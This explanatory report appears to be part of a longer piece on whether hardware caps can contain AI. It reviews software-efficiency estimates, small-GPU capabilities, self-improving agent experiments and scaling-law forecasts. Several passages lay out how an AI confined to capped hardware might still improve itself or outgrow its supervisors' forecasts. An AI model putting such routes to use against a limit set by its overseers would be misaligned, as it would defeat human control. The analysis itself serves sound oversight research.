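Researchers usually measure software efficiency by comparing how much training compute models from different dates needed to reach the same score. If the compute needed falls from 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to 2.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> in a year, software efficiency has quadrupled. Software here includes training data as well as network designs and training methods.

The most quoted estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text, and fitted equations that separate the effects of larger models and more data from those of better methods. The computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months multiplies efficiency by 2<sup>12/8</sup>,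 or 2.8, in a year, which people usually round to 3×. Growth in computing power contributed more to performance than better methods did.

Ho has since pointed out that the equations in that work assume all laboratories have equally good software at any given date, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

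Benchmarks also wear out. Once most models score near 100%, a test no longer separates them, so few tests cover a long period. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into a single scale and worked out the rate from there:

1. They gave each of 179 models a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*. The predicted score depends on *C* − *D* and follows an S-shaped curve, with 50% where the two are equal.
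2. They looked at families of models trained with the same recipe but different amounts of computing *F*. Within a family, *C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*. Three generations of Meta's LLaMA models gave an average *k* of 0.168.
3. They held *k* at that value and calculated *b*, which stands for the quality of the software, for the other models. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year.
4. The yearly gain in efficiency is therefore e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about 6×.

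The answer is sensitive to *k*, because dividing by *k* turns a small change in it into a large change in the exponent. The LLaMA 2 models alone give 4× a year, and the LLaMA 3.1 models give 20×. Across the model families, estimates range from 1× to 50×. The researchers are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. When they tracked the models with the best software instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9×.

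On their scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. With training compute held constant, better software would add about 0.3 a year, so a gain as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would take about three and a half years.

In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher measured how fast the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls. He used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages ten benchmarks. For each level on the index, he picked out the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them and fitted a line through them. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines. Individual lines ranged from 2× to 30,000×, since some rest on only a few models. Overall, he expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with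 an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

A commenter under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* took that spread as a sign that the method is unreliable. He also thought the method overstates progress, because developers increasingly tune models to the benchmarks and because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, shift part of the computing from training to running. He still forecast that the computing needed to match one recent DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold within a year.

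Catching up should be faster than advancing the frontier, because a follower knows that the goal is reachable, can often read how the leader got there, and can train on the leader's output. The figures also cover different things. The 3× estimate ends in 2023 and counts only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, while Scher's covers 2023 to 2025 and includes later training. Ho's best guess is now 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, though he suggests it could easily change.

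*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of running a model to reach a given benchmark score has also fallen, by five- to tenfold a year. Part of that fall comes from competition and better chips, neither of which helps an AI whose hardware stays the same.

### Five years on the same budget

A constant yearly gain compounds. After five years at 3× a year, a fixed training budget can achieve what would have taken a budget 3<sup>5</sup>, or 243, times as large at the start. At 6× a year, the multiple is 6<sup>5</sup>, or 7,776.

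| Gain per year | Source | Value of the same budget after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 243 times |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 7,776 times |
| 16× | MIRI, median | About 1 million times |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted average | About 780 million times |

The last two rows show why a catch-up rate shouldn't be projected far ahead. A follower can't keep gaining that fast once it has caught up.

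Even the rates in the first two rows would make a large difference to what a small machine can do. At 3× a year, training a model to match GPT-3 five years later would take 1.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, which is less than six months' work for one RTX 4090 at its rated speed, if memory were no obstacle. At 6× a year, it would take five and a half days. Forethought's middle estimate of the ceiling on software improvement is 12 powers of ten, which would take 25 years to reach at the slower rate and 15 at the faster.

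The figure of five and a half days is hard to believe, and Ho has a similar doubt about his own guess. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3's software should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two designs look fairly alike. He offers two explanations: most of the gain came from better data, and some improvements help far more on large training runs than on small ones. The second matters for hardware limits because a gain that appears only on large runs doesn't help someone who can't do one.

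### Gains that need a large budget

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the sources of the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 estimate implies for 2012 to 2023. They took a small modern transformer, replaced its improved parts with older ones, and measured how much more computing it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improved parts each reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two.

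The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7×, but a modern transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network most language researchers used before transformers. Published estimates for untested improvements, such as better data, brought the total to about 76×. That leaves a factor of nearly 300 unexplained.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. As the training budget grows, a model's error falls towards a floor, and the part above the floor shrinks as a power of the budget. The power was larger for transformers, so their lead widens with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a transformer to reach a fairly easy error target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

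Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. There the total gain comes to about 3,360×, made up of three factors:

- The move from LSTMs to early transformers gives 352×.
- A better division of the budget between model size and training text, known as Chinchilla scaling, gives 3.7×.
- All the improvements whose value does not depend on scale give 2.6×.

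Measured in doublings, the first two account for 88% of the progress.

This means that a yearly rate of efficiency growth can depend on the design used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of increasingly large transformers that all use mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each word. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two. The series includes no new inventions after the start. The apparent growth comes from larger budgets, which increase the existing design's advantage over the LSTM.

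That kind of growth stops when the budget is capped. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing, including regulation, might substantially slow software progress. They estimate a total gain of perhaps 20× at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, less than the 32× they expect from a decade of better chips.

But one RTX 4090 can perform 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP in two minutes. In a year it can perform 2.6 × 10<sup>21</sup>, a fifth of the large budget in their extrapolation. If their curves hold, a cap of one gaming card would stop the transformer's advantage from growing but leave the card's owner with most of it.

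The extrapolation is long. Ho notes that they ran no experiment above 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, and none with an LSTM above 10<sup>17</sup>. They acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might scale better, and that they tested neither data nor anything invented after 2023. Ho also points out that models improved over the past year though training compute grew little. Better data explains this more easily than scale does.

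Ho thinks scale also matters for the returns to research, *r*. If bigger budgets produced part of the measured progress, estimates of *r* that attribute all of it to research effort are too high. But his higher estimate of the rate of progress raises *r*. On balance, he now considers an intelligence explosion from software alone less likely than he did before, but still possible.

### Progress with the budget held fixed

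Patel and Han (2026) came closest to a direct test, in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took published recipes for building a model and public collections of training text, both from 2019 to 2025, and trained new models from combinations of the two. Each training run used between 10<sup>17</sup> and 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, and they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. An RTX 4090 could complete the largest of these runs in about a day and a half.

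At the largest budget, six years of improvements in data gave a 12.0× gain, and six years of improvements in recipes gave 3.7×. Using both together gave about 15× over the six years, or 1.57× a year. At that rate, a fixed budget would do nine to ten times as much after five years, compared with 243 times at the usual rate. Gundlach and colleagues' small-scale total of 76× over 11 years works out to a similar rate, about 1.5× a year.

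A tenfold gain in five years would weaken a hardware limit much less than a thousandfold one, but it would still eliminate a tenfold safety margin.

Patel and Han list several reasons why their figure is lower than 3×. They used the same tokenizer (the program that cuts text into pieces) throughout, some methods help only in larger models or on longer texts, and the results depend on which recipe represents each year. They also left out reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its results. They credit it with many of the gains of the last two years, so 1.57× may be well below the recent rate even for small models.

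The large share of the gain that comes from data could either limit a self-improving AI or help it. Most of the newer collections are better selections from the same crawl of the web, and selection from a fixed stock can't keep improving for ever. But the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt told Patel and Han that automated researchers could test this kind of improvement directly, by training on different data and comparing the results. Such tests can be small. Patel and Han also suspect that careful selection matters most for small models, which have little spare capacity.

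### What researchers could discover under a cap

All these methods were developed when large computers were available. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how many of them needed such computers, using a catalogue of 36 innovations that went into Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett added up the computation used in the original paper's experiments and recorded the combined speed of the chips.

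| Innovation | What it does | Computing in the original paper | Time on one RTX 4090 at its rated speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Cuts text into reusable pieces | 9 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP | 30 hours |
| Transformer | Provides the basic network design | 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP | Under 6 days |
| RMSNorm | Keeps signals in the network at a steady size | 1.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP | 19 days |
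| FlashAttention | Reduces traffic between chip and memory | 6.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP | 3 months |

Barnett then asked how many of the 36 would have fitted under each of two caps. About half would have fitted if nobody could use more computing than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and about half if nobody could own more than eight H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips. He concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow software progress dramatically.

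By Barnett's figures, eight H100s run at about 8 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, enough to train GPT-3 in a little over a year. Some of the innovations that fail his test matter only to people with many chips. ZeRO, for example, spreads one training run across a cluster, so it would be of no use if nobody had a cluster. Testing it took almost no computation but needed hardware 600 times as fast as an RTX 4090.

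Barnett's count could be too high or too low. He could not see failed experiments, which papers seldom report, or the later work that proved an idea at scale. Researchers short of computing would also use it more sparingly than those he studied and look for different innovations. Experiments used about 2.5 times as much computing each year as the year before, and if that continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will need hardware equal to about a thousand H100s. That trend may partly reflect researchers having more hardware, since people tend to use what they have.

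A University of Chicago team reviewed the literature, ran small tests, and came away less hopeful about small-scale research. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, written by a member of the team, reports that the largest past advances needed large amounts of computing to develop and validate. That seems to contradict the table, where the transformer fits on a gaming card.

Both can be right, because Barnett counted the computing needed to publish the transformer, while the Chicago team asked how much was needed to show its full benefit. The original transformer team used one machine with eight graphics cards, which together were about as fast as one RTX 4090. On Gundlach's figures, most of the benefit appeared only when others built far larger models. Researchers limited to capped machines could therefore have found the transformer without learning how well it scales.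 They would still have had the part of the gain that works on those machines, and they could have measured it there.

### What one graphics card can run

Epoch AI compared the best models that anyone can run on a single gaming graphics card with the best models of any size. The models that ran on an RTX 5090, which costs under $2,500, matched the best overall models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The data end in August 2025, when Alibaba's Qwen3 30B was among the strongest models for one card.

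| Test | Qwen3 30B on one card, July 2025 | OpenAI's o1, December 2024 | OpenAI's GPT-5, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 53 | 52 | 69 |
| GPQA Diamond, hard science questions | 71% | 75% | 85% |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 81% | 84% | 87% |
| LMArena, ratings from users' votes | 1,382 | 1,398 | 1,461 |

Less than two years earlier, Mistral 7B had scored 1 on the same index. Its smaller size explains part of the difference, but a single card could have run either model.

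Small models still trail on the hardest questions. The gap to GPT-5 is 14 points on GPQA Diamond but only 6 on MMLU-Pro. On LMArena, a 79-point difference means users would prefer GPT-5's answer about 61% of the time. Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. A lag in months also understates how far behind a small model is when the best models are improving quickly.

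More recent figures cover open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) of any size, including many too big for one card. Since January 2026, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general index. In cyber capabilities the lag is six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026), a practitioner, guessed that a single RTX 5090 would match GLM 5.2, a large open-weight model, in roughly 18 months.

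A hardware limit that allows one gaming card therefore also allows someone to run a model close to last year's frontier, at least on tests. Training such a model on one card is still impractical, since training gpt-oss-20b on an RTX 4090 would take more than a century.

### Gains borrowed from larger models

Small models also improve through distillation, in which they are trained to imitate a large model's output. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the performance of BERT, a language model from Google, with 40% fewer parameters. Training it took 3% as much computing as training BERT, which is a 33-fold gain in efficiency if the computing used to train BERT is excluded. Because DistilBERT's training depended on BERT, producing it took 103% as much computing as training BERT alone.

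When a small model is distilled from a larger one, researchers usually count only the compute used to train the small model. The 2025 estimate of 6× leaves out models known to be distilled. Scher says catching up may be faster partly because of distillation and synthetic data (text that a model has written for other models to learn from). This probably explains some of the difference between 6× and 16× or 60×, though nobody has measured how much. Leaving out the known cases may not remove the effect entirely. For example, Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI's o3, a frontier model in its day, was partly distilled from the larger GPT-4.5.

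One example from the single-card results is Qwen2.5 32B, which scored 26 on the Artificial Analysis index in September 2024. Four months later DeepSeek released a version of that model, trained on the output of its much larger reasoning model R1, that scored 41. The network was no bigger. DeepSeek had used a lot of compute to develop R1's abilities before transferring some of them to the smaller model, and nobody had discovered how to reach 41 with only a little compute.

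If only one machine is capped, the distinction hardly matters to its supervisor, because the machine can run a better small model every time someone elsewhere trains a better large one. If everyone were capped, there would be no better large models to distill from. Ho makes the corresponding point about the frontier, that distillation reduces the compute needed for a capability somebody already has but does not let the same amount of compute reach a higher one.

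However, the large models that already exist, and the text they have written, would still be available under a universal cap adopted today. Developers could keep distilling them into small models until the small models had learned as much as they could. After that, further progress would have to come from methods that work within the cap. The only controlled measurement of those methods, by Patel and Han, gives 1.57× a year for pre-training and nothing for reinforcement learning.

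## Experiments with AI systems that improve themselves

Human researchers produced almost all the software gains described so far. A hardware limit must also work when an AI produces such gains by itself. Since 2025, several groups have built systems that rewrite their own code, speed up AI training or train other models with little human help.

Chen and colleagues distinguish bounded self-refinement from open-ended recursive self-improvement. In bounded self-refinement, a system improves against a fixed external test, and its gains level off. In the open-ended kind, the system also changes the test or the way it improves, so there is no external standard for what counts as better. Nearly all the papers in their survey study the bounded kind.

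### An agent that rewrites its own code

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools and reading the results. Researchers call everything around the model (its instructions, tools, memory and control program) the harness. An agent can rewrite its harness without changing the model's learned parameters, which takes far less computing than training a new model.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started from a deliberately simple coding agent. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, and had one tool for running commands and another for viewing or overwriting whole files. They then ran this cycle 80 times:

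1. A selection rule picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the logs of the parent's failures and proposes one improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks, and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

For an agent that solves a fraction *a* of its tasks and already has *n* working offspring, the chance of selection is proportional to

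1/(1 + e<sup>−10(*a* − 0.5)</sup>) × 1/(1 + *n*).

An agent that solves half its tasks starts with a selection weight of 0.5, which falls to 0.1 after four offspring. One that solves only 20% starts at 0.05, so weak agents are still occasionally chosen to produce offspring. This mattered because the line that led to the best agent twice passed through a version that scored worse than its parent.

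On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in open-source Python projects, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, with OpenAI's o3-mini solving the tasks. The improved agents could view part of a file, replace specific text, and try a task several times before choosing the best attempt. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

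To see how much of this came from recursion, Zhang and colleagues repeated the search with parts of the method removed. These scores come from samples of each benchmark.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full method | 50% | 38% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23% | 14% |

On SWE-bench, 19 points of the 30-point gain appeared even when the original agent did all the rewriting. The other 11 are the best available estimate of what recursion added, but that estimate may be too high because the full run cost more than twice as much as the run without recursion. Choosing the best of many noisy scores also tends to overstate the chosen agent's ability. The best Polyglot agent scored 38% on the sample but 30.7% on the whole benchmark.

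Switching to a better model raised the Polyglot agent's score as much as all the rewriting of its code had. When Zhang and colleagues replaced o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the original agent, it scored 32.0%. Using the improved harness with Claude 3.5 Sonnet added only 1.3 points. The harness from the SWE-bench run transferred much better, raising the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5%.

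None of these experiments ran on fixed hardware. The models ran on their developers' servers, and the best agents cost more to run than the first one, so some of the gain came from using more computing at run time. Such gains can take a lot of computing. Chen and colleagues cite a comparison of 34 ways to use extra computing on an answer, in which the best gained 7.1 points over ordinary step-by-step reasoning but needed about 20 times as much computing.

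Zhang and colleagues say that the underlying model limits what their system can do, and they leave open whether a longer run would keep improving it. They also prevented the system from changing the archive and the selection rule. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can also edit the improvement procedure. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how well all of an agent's descendants perform.

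### Where rewriting the harness stops

A smaller experiment shows more clearly what a fixed model can and cannot gain. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter model that can run on a gaming graphics card, plan trips of several days. A program scored the plans. Over 13 rounds, a separate model, Kimi K3, studied the results and proposed 26 changes to the harness. On 72 tasks not used in the search, the score rose from 0.16 to 0.30.

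The score is the product of two quantities:

score = share of plans delivered × average quality of delivered plans.

On the tasks used for the search, the share of plans delivered rose from 59% to 88% and the average quality from 0.27 to 0.33. Most of the improvement in quality came from a change in which plans the model finished. When Tian and colleagues compared only the tasks that both versions completed, quality barely changed. If the model had delivered every plan at that quality, it would have scored only 0.33. The share of attempts that failed only because the plan was poor grew from 10% to 28%, since many attempts that used to get stuck now ended in a bad plan.

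Tian and colleagues then trained a small set of additional parameters on 82 of the model's own best attempts. Together with the improved harness, this raised the model's score on unseen tasks to 0.38. Qwen3.5-9B, which has more than twice as many parameters, scored 0.32 without these improvements, so on these tasks the improvements outweighed the difference in size.

Kimi K3 proposed the harness changes and a program written by people chose the training examples, so the small model did not improve itself unaided. The stall at 0.30 also does not establish a ceiling for harness changes, because Tian and colleagues trace it partly to the reports they gave Kimi K3, which put other measures first and did not tally the causes of failure. With better reports, Kimi K3 might have found changes that improved the plans.

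### Savings inside Google

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which Gemini language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it had used algorithms produced this way in its data centres, hardware and software for a year. Google Cloud reports that a better way of scheduling jobs recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Google also reports that AlphaEvolve made one heavily used part of Gemini's training code 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%.

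A large gain in one component may add little to the whole. If making one component of training 23% faster cut the total time by 1%, that component took up only about 5% of the total, and removing it altogether would have saved no more than that. Halving the training time would take about 70 successive savings of 1%.

Gemini helps speed up the training of later Gemini models, but this feedback is slow and depends on Google's staff and a very large stock of hardware. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had become a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips and had proposed a circuit that went into the silicon. In two days, the system also found better rules for managing fast temporary storage, a task that had previously taken people months. These are the company's own claims, and an AI on a capped machine could not benefit from new chips.

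Other companies report much larger speedups for kernels, the short programs that do particular calculations on a chip. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2025) produced kernels 1.25 to 17 times as fast as versions written with PyTorch, a standard programming library. The paper describes the results as competitive with work by human experts, so the upper figures partly reflect how slow the PyTorch versions were.

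People contributed a lot to these experiments. In *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026), people set the goal, the constraints, the tests and the rules for accepting a change. When progress stalled, they switched between GPT and Claude models, among other measures. An AI confined to one small machine would have no second family of models to switch to.

### An AI system that trains another model

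After a model has learned to predict text, developers teach it to follow instructions or reason better, a stage called post-training. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) automated this work for a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model from Nvidia and entered the results in a public contest based on logic puzzles. Their system completed four rounds over several weeks on clusters of data-centre chips. In each round, eight AI agents worked separately, one re-running the baseline and the others trying changes to the training data or method. Another agent then used their results to rewrite the search plan for the next round.

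| Round | Score on the system's internal test | Score on the public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The best human entry scored 0.87, and the system ranked eighth of roughly 4,000 on 1 June 2026. Nobody intervened between setup and submission of the final model.

In round 3, the agents raised the internal score to a record, mainly by training on the kind of puzzle where the model looked weakest, but the leaderboard score hardly moved. Without the leaderboard, round 3 would have looked like the best round. The planning agent responded by asking for changes that might lower the internal score and raise the leaderboard score. Shi and colleagues regard this as a discovery about the search itself. The agent changed its approach without being told to, but its fixed instructions were already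 to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and to watch the gap between the two scores.

The system also started every round from the same model, data pipeline, training code and tests, which people had prepared and checked. Only the written search plan carried over. The trained Nemotron model never became one of the agents doing the research, so a better model in round 2 did not make round 3 more productive. The leaderboard gains were also shrinking, at 0.02, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. Shi and colleagues say the findings come from a single unreplicated campaign with one base model and one benchmark.

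Agents have done much worse on PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which they post-train small models, so the near-tie in Shi and colleagues' contest doesn't mean that agents can match developers at post-training in general. One of the benchmark's tests is the 2025 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. *AutoTrainess* (2026) reports that models post-trained by agents using GPT-5.4 or DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged between 0% and 3.3% on this test, while the developers' released versions averaged 29.2%. In *TrainExplorer* (2026), an agent using the newer Kimi K3 got a small model to 22%, so the gap may be closing.

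### Faster training code from successive models

Anthropic's own results show the steepest rise. The company asks its models to make a piece of AI training code run faster, and the speed-up they achieved rose from about 3× in May 2025 to about 52× in April 2026.

Code that runs 52 times as fast on the same machine does in a week what used to take a year. The speedup this task measures therefore matters for a hardware limit, but it also depends on how inefficient the original code was. At 52×, about 98% of the original running time was avoidable. Code written by experts would have less inefficiency to remove, and no program can run faster than its processors allow.

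The rise from 3× to 52× comes from successive models, not from one model improving itself. Anthropic trained each model using the staff and data centres of a large company. The figures show that newer models are better at a kind of work that self-improvement would need, but not that a model confined to fixed hardware could have made the same progress.

### Why self-improvement loops stall

Evidence of stalling comes mostly from loops that run without an outside check. Chen and colleagues cite Shumailov and colleagues, who found that models trained repeatedly on their own output lose the rarer parts of what they had learned and then degenerate. Zenil's theorem about imitation predicts this kind of decay. Chen and colleagues also cite the Mirror Loop study, in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision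 fell by 55%, but a single outside check in the third round got the answers changing again.

A reliable check doesn't guarantee steady progress. Lin, also cited in the survey, trained models to write code, with a reward that a program could verify. The success rate climbed and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero.

The supply of useful problems can also shrink. In some forms of self-play, one copy of a model generates problems and another learns to solve them. The generating copy tends to settle on a narrow range of problems that earn it a reward, which leaves the solver with little new to learn. Chen and colleagues report that self-improvement is generally stronger when the check is stronger. Proof checkers work best, followed by tests that run the code, AI judges, and lastly a model's confidence in its own answers. They present this as a pattern across the papers,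 not a measured law.

This evidence only partly supports a hardware limit. Proof checkers and code tests run on small computers, so a cap would not remove the best checks. But a cap can make it harder to tell which training changes work. Shi and colleagues point out that with a model of about 124 million parameters, repeating a training run to average out chance variation takes little compute. With 30 billion parameters, every repeat is a full training run on expensive chips, and small improvements become hard to distinguish from luck. A machine that could do only a few such runs might discard good changes and keep bad ones, which in Burtsev's model could push it below the threshold.

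Nobody has an equally easy way to check research judgement. Chen and colleagues describe SoundnessBench, a set of 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from submissions to ICLR, a leading AI conference, with human reviewers' soundness scores. Twelve leading models tended to judge the proposals too favourably, and the researchers who tested them concluded that such models can't yet reliably screen proposals for rigour on their own. In ResearchArena, another test in the survey, AI agents carried out whole research projects. When automated reviewers saw only the manuscripts, the best agent's papers scored as well as the average human submission to ICLR, but reviewers who also examined the code and data rated them lower.

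Poor judgement would slow a self-improving AI, but it could still make some gains. Building faster kernels and better harnesses mostly requires engineering and a clear way to score results, and the agents have done best in those areas.

### What a direct test would need

No published experiment described here shows sustained recursive improvement on fixed hardware. The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closest, because its improved agents made later improvements, but its model never changed and its better agents used more computing. These experiments also provide no good evidence that such improvement is impossible, since none of them set out to test it under a fixed computing budget. A direct test would need:

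- a model stored on the capped machine, with no access to other models or newly published methods;
- permission for the system to change its harness, its learned parameters and its procedure for choosing changes;
- a comparison run with the same total computing, in which the original system makes every change;
- new tasks for the final scores, with the same running compute for each task and unchanged test conditions, which can otherwise produce unexpected gains;
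- several repetitions, and enough rounds to show whether equal gains take more or less time as the system improves.

The last requirement would connect the experiment to the growth models. Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes 30 days. If the next two take about 21 and 15 days, growth is accelerating, consistent with *r* = 2. If they take about 40 and 55 days, growth is slowing, consistent with *r* = 0.7. No experiment has yet measured three doublings under these conditions, and three would still be too few to predict the rest of the curve.

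A modest version of this experiment is affordable. In a year, one RTX 4090 could complete about 260 training runs of 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, the largest size that Patel and Han used. Models trained from scratch on that budget would probably be too weak to do research, so the test would have to start from a capable open-weight model and let the system adjust it. If the system stopped improving, the result would apply only to that starting model and search method, because another group could get further on the same card with a better harness or a better way of reporting failures.

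## How well capability has been predicted from computing power

Someone setting a hardware limit needs to predict what any system might do on that machine, including systems nobody has built yet, but an experiment on one capped machine shows only what one system did. The standard objection to the proposal is that such forecasts fail because intelligence can grow beyond what the forecaster expected.

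### Why a capable system might surprise its supervisors

Anyone who could predict a chess champion's every move could play as well as the champion by making those moves. By the same reasoning, people can't list in advance all the methods that a mind more capable than theirs would find. A supervisor may find that no known way for a system to become dangerous would work on a small machine, and the system may still discover one that does.

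You can often predict an outcome without predicting the moves that lead to it. A beginner playing a chess champion can't foresee the champion's moves but can be fairly sure of losing. You can also predict that a player with only a king left won't give checkmate, however brilliant they are, because the rules don't allow it. A limit on memory likewise holds for every program, including those nobody has imagined.

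This reply works only where somebody knows all the rules. Engineers know enough about a memory chip to say how many bits it can hold. Nobody has comparable rules for deceiving people or finding flaws in their software, so nobody can work out from a system's memory size how much harm it could do.

A human brain is roughly three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has broadly the same parts, yet humans build nuclear reactors while chimpanzees make simple tools. Someone who plotted tool use against brain size among apes would hardly have predicted that tripling brain size would lead to writing. If machine capability increases with hardware in a similar way, a limit that allows three times the hardware of a harmless system might allow a dangerous one.

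Culture may explain much of the difference. People with brains as large as ours lived for well over 100,000 years without farming or writing, and a person raised alone today would invent neither. Perhaps the larger brain mainly made people better at learning from each other, and accumulated knowledge explains the rest of the difference. In that case, the comparison is only weak evidence that a little more hardware makes a single mind vastly more capable.

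That explanation supports a hardware limit less than it seems to. Humanity went from stone tools to nuclear reactors while brain size stayed roughly constant, so it made enormous gains without better hardware for each mind. This took a great deal of time and, by the end, billions of brains. A lone AI on a capped machine has neither, but its training text may already contain much of what those people worked out.

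### What scaling laws predict

The most precise forecasts from computing power come from scaling laws. They predict a language model's loss, which is its average error in predicting text. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form, which in simpler letters is

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>*α*</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>*β*</sup>.

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the amount of training text. *E* is the loss that remains however large *N* and *D* become, and researchers fit all the constants to past training runs. Training compute is proportional to *N* × *D*. If a developer divides the compute budget well between the two, the loss above *E* falls as a power of the budget. With an exponent of 0.15, for example, each tenfold increase in compute removes 29% of the remaining loss above *E*.

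Many researchers had found these laws unreliable for small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues traced this to hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as how fast the model learns. They found no law when they tried only four combinations of settings at each model size, but 256 combinations gave them an accurate one from models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The smallest of these models trains in under an hour on one graphics card.

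A system on a capped machine could use the same approach to learn about models too large for it to train. Lourie, Cho and colleagues used small models to study a question that had taken the field years to settle: where to put a component that steadies the signals in a transformer. They found that one position works better as models grow. Small experiments can therefore ease a compute bottleneck, though they warn that extrapolating the loss itself compounds small errors.

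Even with a perfect forecast of the loss, a supervisor could not tell which skills a model will have. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined results on 46 tasks and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18, or 39%. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped, fluctuated or showed no trend. The pattern could also change with details of the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, scores for one group's models rose along a smooth curve, while scores for another group's went up and down.

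*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learns to predict task scores instead of fitting a standard curve to them. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99%, 44% lower than with the usual curves. This would be accurate enough for most commercial planning, but a single dangerous skill is enough to make a limit fail, and a low average error doesn't rule out a large error on that skill.

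All these forecasts also assume a particular way of building models. A better method changes the constants in the curve relating computing power to capability, so a hardware limit based on today's curve will allow more capability than intended as software improves.

### Whether skills appear suddenly

In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported that some skills were absent from smaller models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) gives examples from their work, including multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Also in 2022, Ganguli and colleagues argued that dangerous skills might appear in this way too. If so, tests on models just below a limit may not reveal the dangerous skills of models just above it.

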